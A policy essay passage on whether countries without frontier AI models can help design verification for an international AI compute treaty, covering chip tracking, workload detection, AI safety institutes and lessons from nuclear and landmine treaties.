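Dropping India, Pakistan and Israel from the list of required ratifications would not have brought the treaty into force, because the three largest powers haven't ratified it either. A treaty in force without those powers would be a poor test ban, since its inspectors couldn't visit the countries most likely to test.

An easier rule, however, might have changed what those powers did. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries. As the start date approached, the Clinton administration argued that the United States would lose posts and influence if the treaty began without it, and the Senate approved it in April 1997, the month it took effect. Senators deciding on the test ban two years later faced no such deadline, because that treaty couldn't take effect until India and the other holdouts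 ratified it. This one comparison can't prove that the rule made the difference, since the Senate may have cared more about nuclear weapons than chemical ones.

The drafters of a compute cap could easily make the same mistake. Data centres, like reactors, show which countries might develop the dangerous technology, but many countries that have them don't plan to. If a treaty could not take effect until every country with large AI data centres had ratified it, Malaysia would have a veto despite having no leading national model, and so would any such government with a grievance against Washington or Beijing. If the drafters felt they had to name countries, they could copy the fallback that Ramaker proposed in June 1996, so that a refusal could delay the treaty by no more than a fixed number of years.

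## What designing AI verification takes, and who has it

Norway, which has never had a nuclear weapons program, helped design the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban. Whether a country without a frontier model could help design AI verification depends on what the inspectors would need to know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), which drew on interviews with 18 experts, concludes that experience in computer security research would be especially useful. It also calls for people who understand chips, distributed computing and large language models, and many researchers who have never worked on a leading model do.

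To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to find the chips, confirm what they are computing, protect the owner's secrets while doing so, and test the finished model. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so doing one of these tasks very well wouldn't make up for neglecting another.

### Finding the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure they stay there. This takes access and staff more than new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as feasible today, though labour-intensive.

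A chip could also help prove its own location. Servers at known places send it a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after time t means that

distance ≤ ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, so the method is only as good as the protection of that key. Designing it takes chip engineers and cryptographers. Tracking chips from the factory depends on suppliers' records, which gives Taiwan and South Korea more to contribute than most countries with national models.

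Finding hidden data centres requires intelligence agencies and people who know how data centres are built. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can identify large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed four smaller ones. On MIRI's optimistic assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is almost eighty times MIRI's proposed limit, so satellites alone couldn't enforce a cap that low.

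Frontier AI projects involve many people, who might reveal what satellites miss. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini, and those counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence are three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, and they need little new technology. Middle powers have intelligence agencies, but few can match the reach of American or Chinese ones. Private researchers can also do some of the work. Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

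### Confirming what a cluster computes

A chip's electricity use reveals a good deal about the work it is doing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson built a detector from examples of permitted work only, such as idling or answering prompts, so that it would flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of AI training that Kimpson had mixed with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

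The check depends on honest, complete recordings of permitted work, and it can fail without warning if those recordings are corrupted. Kimpson's test model was about 400 times smaller than the larger Apertus, and nobody in the experiment adapted their methods to beat the detector. The result is encouraging for one chip, but it is far from a system ready for use in a treaty. Still, the experiment needed only electrical measurement, statistics and a little machine learning. Kimpson is a mathematician in Melbourne, and the chip was at Amodo, a research company in Sheffield.

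A stronger check is to repeat some of the declared work. A developer saves copies of a model as it trains, along with the code and data that led from each copy to the next. Inspectors choose some of the steps between copies, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results with the saved copies. They then add up the chip time that the verified work accounts for.

Suppose 10,000 H100s run around the clock and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of their time. The missing 5 per cent equals 500 H100s running full-time, which could exceed MIRI's cap in just over three weeks. But honest operators also have gaps, because chips fail, wait for data or run below full speed. Judging whether a gap has an innocent cause takes experience with large training jobs, so having trained a big model helps most here. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a cluster should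 run as an open research problem, though they presume that AI companies already do some of this work to get more from their hardware.

For clusters used only to answer users, Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the flow of data instead. A group of 128 chips, for example, could be linked by fast connections, with only a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry text to users, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Network engineers could probably set this up with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

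### Protecting secrets

No AI company wants to show a foreign inspector its model or its customers' conversations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a "hash" of the passing data for inspectors to keep, while the company kept the data itself. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but that nobody can turn back into the original.

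Later, inspectors could pick some fingerprints and require the company to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, which would report only whether the company had followed the rules. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks doesn't depend on how much data the cluster handles, so the secure facility can be much smaller than the cluster. If only one record in ten thousand is false, it takes roughly ten times as many checks to have the same chance.

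The design also does not need a processor that both sides trust. Simple optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so the company can see everything the inspectors receive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The work requires skills in cryptography, network engineering and hardware security. Cankaya's team included researchers from Oxford and from RWTH Aachen University in Germany.

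Frontier laboratories have little head start in designing AI verification. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the specific problems had received little or no work. Ordinary computer security usually assumes that the chip's designer, its manufacturer or the cloud company is honest, but treaty inspectors must allow for the possibility that a government has all three working together to deceive them.

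### The British and Norwegian warhead inspections

Nuclear disarmament has a similar problem with secrets. A country that agrees to dismantle a warhead can't let foreign inspectors look inside, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it from helping them learn how to build one. In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began designing inspections together. NORSAR and Norway's institutes for defence research, nuclear energy and radiation protection took part.

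The two countries jointly developed an "information barrier", a radiation detector that measures gamma rays from a closed container and compares them with an agreed standard for weapons plutonium. Inspectors see only a light that means yes or no, because the full measurements could reveal the warhead's design. Both sides worked on the electronics and software, so each could check that the device did nothing else.

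In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Britain and Norway swapped roles. The Norwegians played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Swapping roles gave the British a better idea of how a host's security rules look to an inspector, and showed the Norwegians why a host would refuse requests that seem reasonable. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on giving inspectors access to a sensitive site without exposing its secrets.

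They left some hard problems unsolved. Inspectors struggle to prove that nobody has altered the detector once the host has had it to itself. They also need a way to confirm that the first object the host shows them is a real warhead. No disarmament treaty has used the device so far, so the project is evidence that a state without nuclear weapons can help design inspections, but not that its help leads to an agreement.

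Norway still needed a partner with nuclear weapons, because only a nuclear-armed state could say which information it had to protect and how its weapons facilities worked. An AI project would probably need a frontier company for the same reason. But a country without a frontier company would start with an advantage over Norway. Norwegian engineers could never practise on a warhead of their own, while many countries can buy AI chips and download an open-weight model only months behind the best.

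Britain and Norway have begun to cooperate on AI too. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), their ministers promised to explore sharing good practice in AI security and testing. The statement is non-binding and doesn't cover treaty inspections.

### Testing models at the UK AI Security Institute

To test a finished model, evaluators give it tasks, such as planning a cyberattack, and measure how far it gets and whether its safeguards hold. Treaty inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they test is the one the company uses. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could use this area to check a model's identity without seeing its weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

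Britain became a leader in this work without a state-owned frontier model. It founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and by October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. AISI says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources.

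AISI also built Inspect, a free software tool for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). This influence is modest, but it resembles what the Swedish and Norwegian seismologists had, since other countries adopt the methods of whoever has done the work.

The institute depends on people who have built frontier models. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its chief technology officer used to lead a governance team at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's presence in London presumably helps with recruitment, and most countries have nothing comparable nearby. Still, Britain hired people with this experience without paying for a frontier model of its own.

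Testing also needs computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A testing institute with good staff but few chips could wrongly conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

### Access by permission

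AISI can't force a company to let it test anything. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI said that Anthropic had kept the model Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States.

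Access returned after 17 days, following talks between the two governments. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. But Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

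LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Narayan would also argue for developing more technology in Britain, to give the country a greater say over AI. That may increase Britain's bargaining power, but even if Britain had its own frontier model, AISI would still have needed American permission to test Mythos 5.1 and other American models.

A law or treaty could create a legal right to access. The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission power to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation, and that power rests on the size of the European market rather than the quality of European models. An international verification agreement would require the United States and China to accept inspections. So although AISI's dependence on goodwill is a serious weakness today, we can infer little from it about whether its staff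 could design or carry out such inspections.

### Other institutes and the money for verification

Japan set up its AI safety institute in February 2024 under a government IT agency. Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University, and Canada announced its own in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. Japan and Canada have national AI programs, but their institutes are meant to study and test models, not to build leading ones. Singapore has gained a prominent role without a leading national program.

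These three were among the ten founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have jointly tested the same models to find out why their results differ. Singapore led an exercise that covered ten languages, and a later one examined AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Joint testing exposes differences in method before they matter in a dispute, much as the seismologists' trials did. But China wasn't a founding member, so the network hasn't had to produce results that Washington and Beijing would both accept.

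Public funding for checks on clusters is less developed. Britain's research agency ARIA has a program of nearly £50 million called Scaling Trust, but the program aims to help AI agents cooperate securely and check one another, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Some of the cryptography may carry over to verifying treaties. In October 2026 Narayan suggested that Britain could build on its history in chip design to develop AI verification, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

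Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to plan research with ARIA on verification or on ways to trace AI agents. Amodo's head, writing as tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, says AISI should first join existing projects, and admits that Amodo stands to benefit. There may be an American partner. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a verification project in a US national laboratory and suggests cooperation with Safeguarded AI, a British research program. The proposed cooperation is on research and isn't conditional on a British frontier model.

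### What training a national model would add

Staffing is the strongest argument for a country training its own frontier models. People who have kept thousands of chips working together know what normal failures look like and can tell when an operator's explanation doesn't make sense. Governments struggle to hire them because AI companies pay far more. A national program gives them a reason to stay in the country and trains their successors.

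A program also gives engineers hardware they can fit with sensors, interrupt mid-job and use to try to defeat their own checks. Few companies would allow that on machines serving customers. Inspectors trained in a public program would also depend less on the firms they inspect, both for technical advice and for their next job.

None of the work of designing verification requires a frontier model. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Switzerland trained Apertus at or near that scale, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, although the model is far behind the best. For many purposes, a public cluster with a few thousand chips would be enough, and some experiments need only one chip.

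| What verification designers need | Modest public cluster | National frontier program |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for testing sensors and network devices | Yes | Yes |
| A computer for rerunning samples of declared work | Yes, if both sides can secure it | Only if kept apart from the program's own work |
| Staff who have trained a model on thousands of chips | Yes, if the cluster trains one | Yes |
| Experience with hundreds of thousands of chips | No | Possibly |
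| Independence from the companies under inspection | Mostly | Yes, but as a competitor |
| Access to other countries' newest models | No | No |

A frontier program can make its owner less welcome as an inspector. An American company would worry that engineers from a rival French or Korean laboratory might take its methods home. Baker and colleagues note that governments may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal information, though third parties take longer to set up and have weaker intelligence capabilities. Switzerland, for example, would be a less threatening inspector than a country trying to overtake the company.

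The public cluster would also be cheap by comparison. Excluding buildings and electricity, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million at the 2025 prices used earlier, less than half of AISI's annual budget. Britain already has more than that in its public computers. ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* describes a £50 million test bed for new AI hardware that the agency is backing, intended for start-ups and research groups. A similar facility could let engineers from several countries try out inspection equipment together.

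A cluster of that size couldn't reproduce every problem that arises when hundreds of thousands of chips work on one model. The designers would need trials at American and Chinese data centres, with the companies' engineers present, to find the rest. A second-tier national program would need those trials too, because its own cluster would also be too small.

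## Treaties brokered by states without the weapon

Engineers can design inspections without a frontier model, but somebody still has to persuade governments to accept a limit. Governments that lacked the weapon, or were ready to give it up, did much to bring about three arms treaties. The states with the largest stockpiles joined only one of the three.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed | Main possessors |
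|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 others | Five inside; India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | Any 40 | The United States, Russia and China outside |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | Any 50 | All nine nuclear-armed states outside |

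### Ireland's proposal to the nuclear powers

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and France was close. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers promise not to supply the weapons to anyone else, and that other countries promise not to make them. He feared that a small country might use one crude bomb in a local quarrel and draw in the superpowers. Ireland had no bomb program or nuclear power industry.

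The United States wanted to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. According to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*, the State Department called Aiken's idea "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it. Aiken withdrew his draft and settled for a vote on one paragraph, which said that more nuclear powers would endanger peace and make disarmament harder. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc supported it, and countries friendly to the United States were among those that abstained.

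Aiken reintroduced his proposal every year. Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* attributes his breakthrough largely to John F. Kennedy, whose administration was willing to overrule reluctant allies in 1961. The Irish also chose wording that avoided the question of sharing weapons within an alliance. The General Assembly adopted their resolution on 4 December 1961. A junior member of the delegation recalls in The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament* that the decision was unanimous.

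Ireland then left the details to the nuclear powers and the negotiators in Geneva, who knew more about nuclear energy and had more at stake. This is a point in favour of the broker hypothesis, since a country with no program could supply the basic bargain even though it didn't feel qualified to write the technical terms.

### What the non-aligned states added

From 1962 the talks took place in a Geneva committee with five countries from each Cold War alliance and eight from neither: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. The superpowers were deadlocked for years over an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, which would have given West Germany a share of control. Jonathan Hunt's chapter in *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*, edited by Lottaz and Iwama, describes how the eight used that time. In 1965 they won a UN resolution demanding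 "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between countries with the bomb and countries without it.

The United States gave up the fleet in 1966. On 24 August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts, and the Acronym Institute describes the final text as largely the product of their bilateral talks. The eight could still press for changes, and three of them did, from very different positions.

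Sweden could probably have built a bomb. Its negotiator, Alva Myrdal, wanted the treaty to come with a complete test ban and an end to the production of bomb material, because those measures would also restrain the nuclear powers. She and the Swedish foreign minister warned that their country might otherwise need its own weapons. The threat was not very convincing by 1967, when 73 per cent of Swedes opposed having the bomb, and Sweden got neither measure.

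India was more worried about its security, since it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China had tested a bomb two years later. In 1967 an adviser to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi toured four capitals asking for protection against a Chinese nuclear attack. The superpowers offered to act through the UN Security Council, which fell well short of a guarantee. India also objected that the treaty would put tighter limits on countries that might build a bomb than on those still adding to their arsenals, and it never signed.

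Mexico had no bomb program, but it had led the negotiation of the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which opened for signature in February 1967. Mexico's amendments to the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty moved a promise to pursue disarmament talks from the preamble into the binding text, as Article VI, and strengthened the right to assistance with peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers had a reason to listen because they wanted a large majority in the General Assembly. In May 1968 the American ambassador expected 80 votes, while his Soviet counterpart expected only 60. Alfonso García Robles, Mexico's deputy foreign minister, said that some further changes would bring the total above 100.

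The superpowers accepted most of these changes but refused one that would have effectively frozen their own arsenals. On 12 June the Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

Another chapter in Lottaz and Iwama's book, by Thomas Jonter, credits Sweden and Mexico jointly with Article VI. Sweden may have benefited from its nuclear expertise, which helped it argue about inspections. But Mexico did at least as well without a nuclear program, because it could bring in Latin American votes. Article VI set no deadline, and Myrdal called it a "promissory note".

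### The fight over inspections

The superpowers' August 1967 drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the article on inspections blank. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, but it had a strong nuclear industry and could clearly build them. It already accepted inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body, as did Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. These five didn't want inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency as well. They feared that foreign inspectors would pass on industrial secrets, and that their competitors in the nuclear-armed countries would escape the same scrutiny.

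The Soviet Union would not rely on NATO allies to inspect one another. A compromise in January 1968 allowed countries to make inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency alone or as a group. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the agency could check their work. The United States and Britain also offered to let the agency inspect their civilian nuclear plants, to show that they weren't seeking a commercial advantage.

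Here the ability to build a bomb probably did give West Germany influence, though its industry and its place in NATO would have given it some anyway. The superpowers badly wanted West Germany in the treaty, and they changed the inspection rules to get it. The five didn't ratify until 1975, after they had settled the details with the agency. Owners of national AI laboratories could easily make the same objection about industrial secrets, and they might win similar concessions if the leading powers wanted them in an agreement.

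None of this gave West Germany a legal veto, because the treaty needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other countries. Requiring those three to ratify carried little risk because they had already agreed on the text. The treaty took effect in March 1970 without West Germany, Japan, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa or Brazil. France and China didn't join until 1992.

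If the Non-Proliferation Treaty had required ratification by every country on the 1996 test ban's list, it would still not be in force today. Its looser rule had a drawback, since India, Pakistan and South Africa all built bombs outside the treaty. But the members kept the treaty despite these programs, so none of the three had a veto in practice either.

### South Africa and the 1995 extension

The NPT required a majority of its members to decide after 25 years whether to make it permanent or extend it for a fixed period or periods. All five recognised nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent, as InDepthNews' *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference in Retrospect* notes. Many non-aligned governments preferred renewals of 25 years, which would let them press the nuclear powers to disarm.

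South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs under apartheid. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in 1990, and the country joined the treaty in 1991. After the first democratic election, in 1994, South Africa's diplomats quietly prepared to propose extending the treaty in 15-year periods, each requiring a new vote.

*Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) uses archives and interviews to show how that plan collapsed. About two weeks before the conference, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled the diplomats and chose permanent extension, along with a set of disarmament principles. Two officials had a day to draft the principles. One of them, du Preez, writes in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that Mbeki argued that freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation was like a basic human right. Onderco and Van Wyk think he was probably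 also considering relations with Washington, since President Clinton had asked him in person for help.

The principles called for a complete test ban, a ban on producing material for bombs, and smaller arsenals. Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, who presided over the conference, made the South African draft the basis for a compromise. He avoided a divisive vote by getting the members to agree that a majority supported extension. They adopted the principles together with the permanent extension.

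It is hard to say how much the compromise depended on South Africa. Canada had collected 103 signatures for permanent extension, and only about 90 were needed. But du Preez doubts that all the signatories would have voted that way in public, and two campaign groups that studied the speeches counted at most 73 firm supporters. *A subtle call to greatness* credits the United States, which in its account outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's governments. Onderco and Van Wyk conclude that the extension would probably have passed even against South African opposition, but only after a bitter fight that would have weakened the treaty. Their account is the most convincing, because du Preez belonged to the delegation he praises and the account crediting the United States doesn't explain where the principles came from.

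The old bomb program gave South Africa moral standing. Its foreign minister could tell the conference that his country had destroyed its weapons because it expected the treaty to keep it safe. The program did much less for the country's diplomatic skill. Peter Goosen, its leading official on the subject, later said that the delegation had been "complete babes in the wood". Some of his ideas came out of conversations, begun in 1993, with a diplomat from Canada, which had never had a bomb.

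Under the compromise, the countries without nuclear weapons gave up any future vote on whether the treaty should continue, in return for principles that nobody could enforce. In 2000 a group that included South Africa, Ireland, Mexico and Sweden won a further promise from the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals. Du Preez now describes the main agreements of those years as "long forgotten, if not shredded".

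### The mine ban and the states that left it

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, often years after the war has ended. In May 1996, talks to tighten an existing weapons convention produced only weak limits on mines, because the participants decided by consensus and the major military powers opposed a ban.

Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return by December 1997 to sign a ban. Austria drafted the text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo, where a two-thirds majority could decide if consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before some of the rules applied. The conference refused, and the Americans stayed out. In December, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 governments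 signed, but Russia and China did not.

Many of these brokers had mines themselves. Canada destroyed its last stocks, about 90,000 mines in all, shortly before the signing. South Africa, whose ambassador chaired the Oslo talks, destroyed more than 300,000. The brokers were asking other governments to join them in giving up mines, which they could do without much risk to their own defence.

The Mine Ban Treaty took effect in 1999, and more than 160 countries have joined it. Members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Legal trade in mines has almost stopped, and the United States has hardly laid any since 1991, though it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. A ban can achieve this without the countries that hold the most mines because each member's restraint is useful by itself. For example, a farmer in Mozambique is safer if his own army stops laying mines, whatever the Chinese army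 does.

That reasoning is weaker for a country that expects an invasion. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's in February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine, already at war, announced that it was suspending its obligations.

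Human Rights Watch objected in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the withdrawals needlessly put civilians at risk. The Finnish government said it still supported the treaty's humanitarian goals (Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). But Reuters reported in *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) that Finland and Lithuania were preparing to make mines again.

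All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty. Russia's refusal did the treaty little harm for more than two decades, but it has since come close to blocking the ban in practice along Russia's western border. The damage has stayed regional so far, because mines in Finland give a distant country such as Brazil no reason to want its own.

### A nuclear ban without nuclear powers

Many governments without nuclear weapons grew tired of waiting for the disarmament promised in Article VI. In 2016 Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa persuaded the UN General Assembly to open talks on a complete ban. As with the landmine treaty, they chose a forum where no single country could block the result.

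On 7 July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. Canada and Norway had led the campaign against landmines, which they could do without, but they also stayed away because they rely on American nuclear weapons through NATO.

The nuclear weapons ban treaty took effect in January 2021, after 50 ratifications. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) lists 75 parties and another 26 signatories. The treaty forbids developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, but none of these states has any. The world still has more than 12,000 warheads, and the UN expects the number to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

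Supporters reply that the ban works gradually, by making the weapons shameful and illegal. In a 2025 declaration, reported in MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025), the parties said that nuclear deterrence depends on a risk that threatens everybody's survival. They also regard the ban as a complement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ban also obliges members to help the victims of nuclear tests and to clean up contaminated land, obligations that the UN's disarmament chief singles out in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

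There is little evidence that stigma influences states with nuclear weapons. Supporters cite investors such as the Dutch pension fund ABP, which announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, but these companies hardly depend on any one shareholder because governments pay for the weapons from taxes. The mine ban is a better precedent because it seems to have influenced the United States, which never joined it. However, American generals could manage without most of their mines, while nuclear deterrence is central to American strategy.

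No nuclear-armed state is known to have given up any warheads because of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty might still make governments more reluctant to use them, but that effect would be hard to detect because no country had used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 70 years before the treaty existed.

### When outsiders succeed

States without a weapon brought the leading states that had it into a treaty when those states already wanted the treaty's effects. The United States and the Soviet Union joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they wanted fewer nuclear rivals, and all five recognised nuclear powers wanted it to last. Ireland contributed an early proposal, Mexico contributed acceptable wording, and South Africa won other countries' support. When states without the weapon asked those that had it to give up their own, they mostly got promises.

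This condition can make brokers look less useful than they are, because governments change their minds. The United States opposed Aiken's idea in 1958 and supported it three years later. Kennedy had his own reasons, and in 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. But Aiken had kept a workable proposal in front of the General Assembly until an American president wanted one, which any UN member could have done with enough persistence.

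States without a weapon can also broker a successful treaty without the states that have it if members benefit from their own restraint, as they did with landmines. Some AI rules work this way. A country that forbids its police to use a particular AI system protects its own citizens even if no other country does the same. A compute cap or a pause is different because a country that stops training models gets little protection if the United States and China continue. Brokers of those agreements would need both countries to want a limit, or would have to keep a proposal ready until they did.

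Aiken would probably have been less credible if Ireland had been working on a bomb, because his appeal to other countries not to build one would have sounded like an attempt to keep out competitors. His critics in the Irish parliament complained that a "tiny country" had no business telling the great powers what to do about nuclear weapons, but Ireland's lack of nuclear ambitions made it easier for other governments to believe that he was not seeking an advantage for his country.

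The other brokers gained influence from their weapons programs mainly by giving them up. South Africa's 1995 speech was influential because the country had dismantled its bombs, and Canada could press others to destroy their mines because it was destroying its own. Sweden was in a more awkward position because it presented itself as a champion of disarmament while trying to bargain with a bomb it might build. India was the least willing to give up the option of building a bomb, and it ended up as a holdout.

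A government with a national AI model could gain credibility as a broker by offering to put its own laboratory under the proposed limit first. Others might believe the offer because the government would be giving something up.

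## AI summits hosted by countries with national champions

The governments that have hosted global AI summits have mostly used them to promote their AI industries rather than offer to limit them. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted or co-hosted one since November 2023. All four had national champions, companies that a government backs or celebrates as its country's best hope in an industry, though Britain's was American-owned. Over the same period, the focus of the summit declarations shifted from catastrophic risk to economic development.

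| Summit | Prominent AI developers in the host country | Countries endorsing the declaration | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Google DeepMind | 28, including the United States and China | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Naver, Samsung | 10, including the United States but not China | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Mistral | 58, including China but not the United States or Britain | 6 |
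| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sarvam, BharatGen | 86 at first, later 92, including the United States and China | 0 |

The European Union endorsed all four declarations, none of which is legally binding. The counts in the last column come from Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The count of six references makes Paris look slightly better than it should, because two of them are in a sentence praising the earlier summits.

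### Safety texts from Britain and South Korea

Britain had industrial plans for AI before it hosted the first summit. In April 2023 the government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, partly to build "sovereign" capabilities for public services. By November, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. During the summit, ministers tripled the budget for public AI computers to £300 million.

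They still kept the meeting on their chosen subject, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives as the safe development of frontier AI. The 28 countries recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed to study the risks together and base national policies on them, but allowed that a "pro-innovation" approach might also be important. Singh and colleagues add that countries and companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. China did not join that second agreement.

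South Korea co-hosted the next summit with Britain. Six weeks earlier, its government had promised 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI and AI chips by 2027. The heads of Samsung and Naver pledged to make their AI safer, according to Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024). The agenda grew to cover innovation and inclusion as well as safety, and Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* called the agreement on all three the meeting's biggest achievement. Ministers also encouraged the use of low-power AI chips, which Korean companies hoped to sell.

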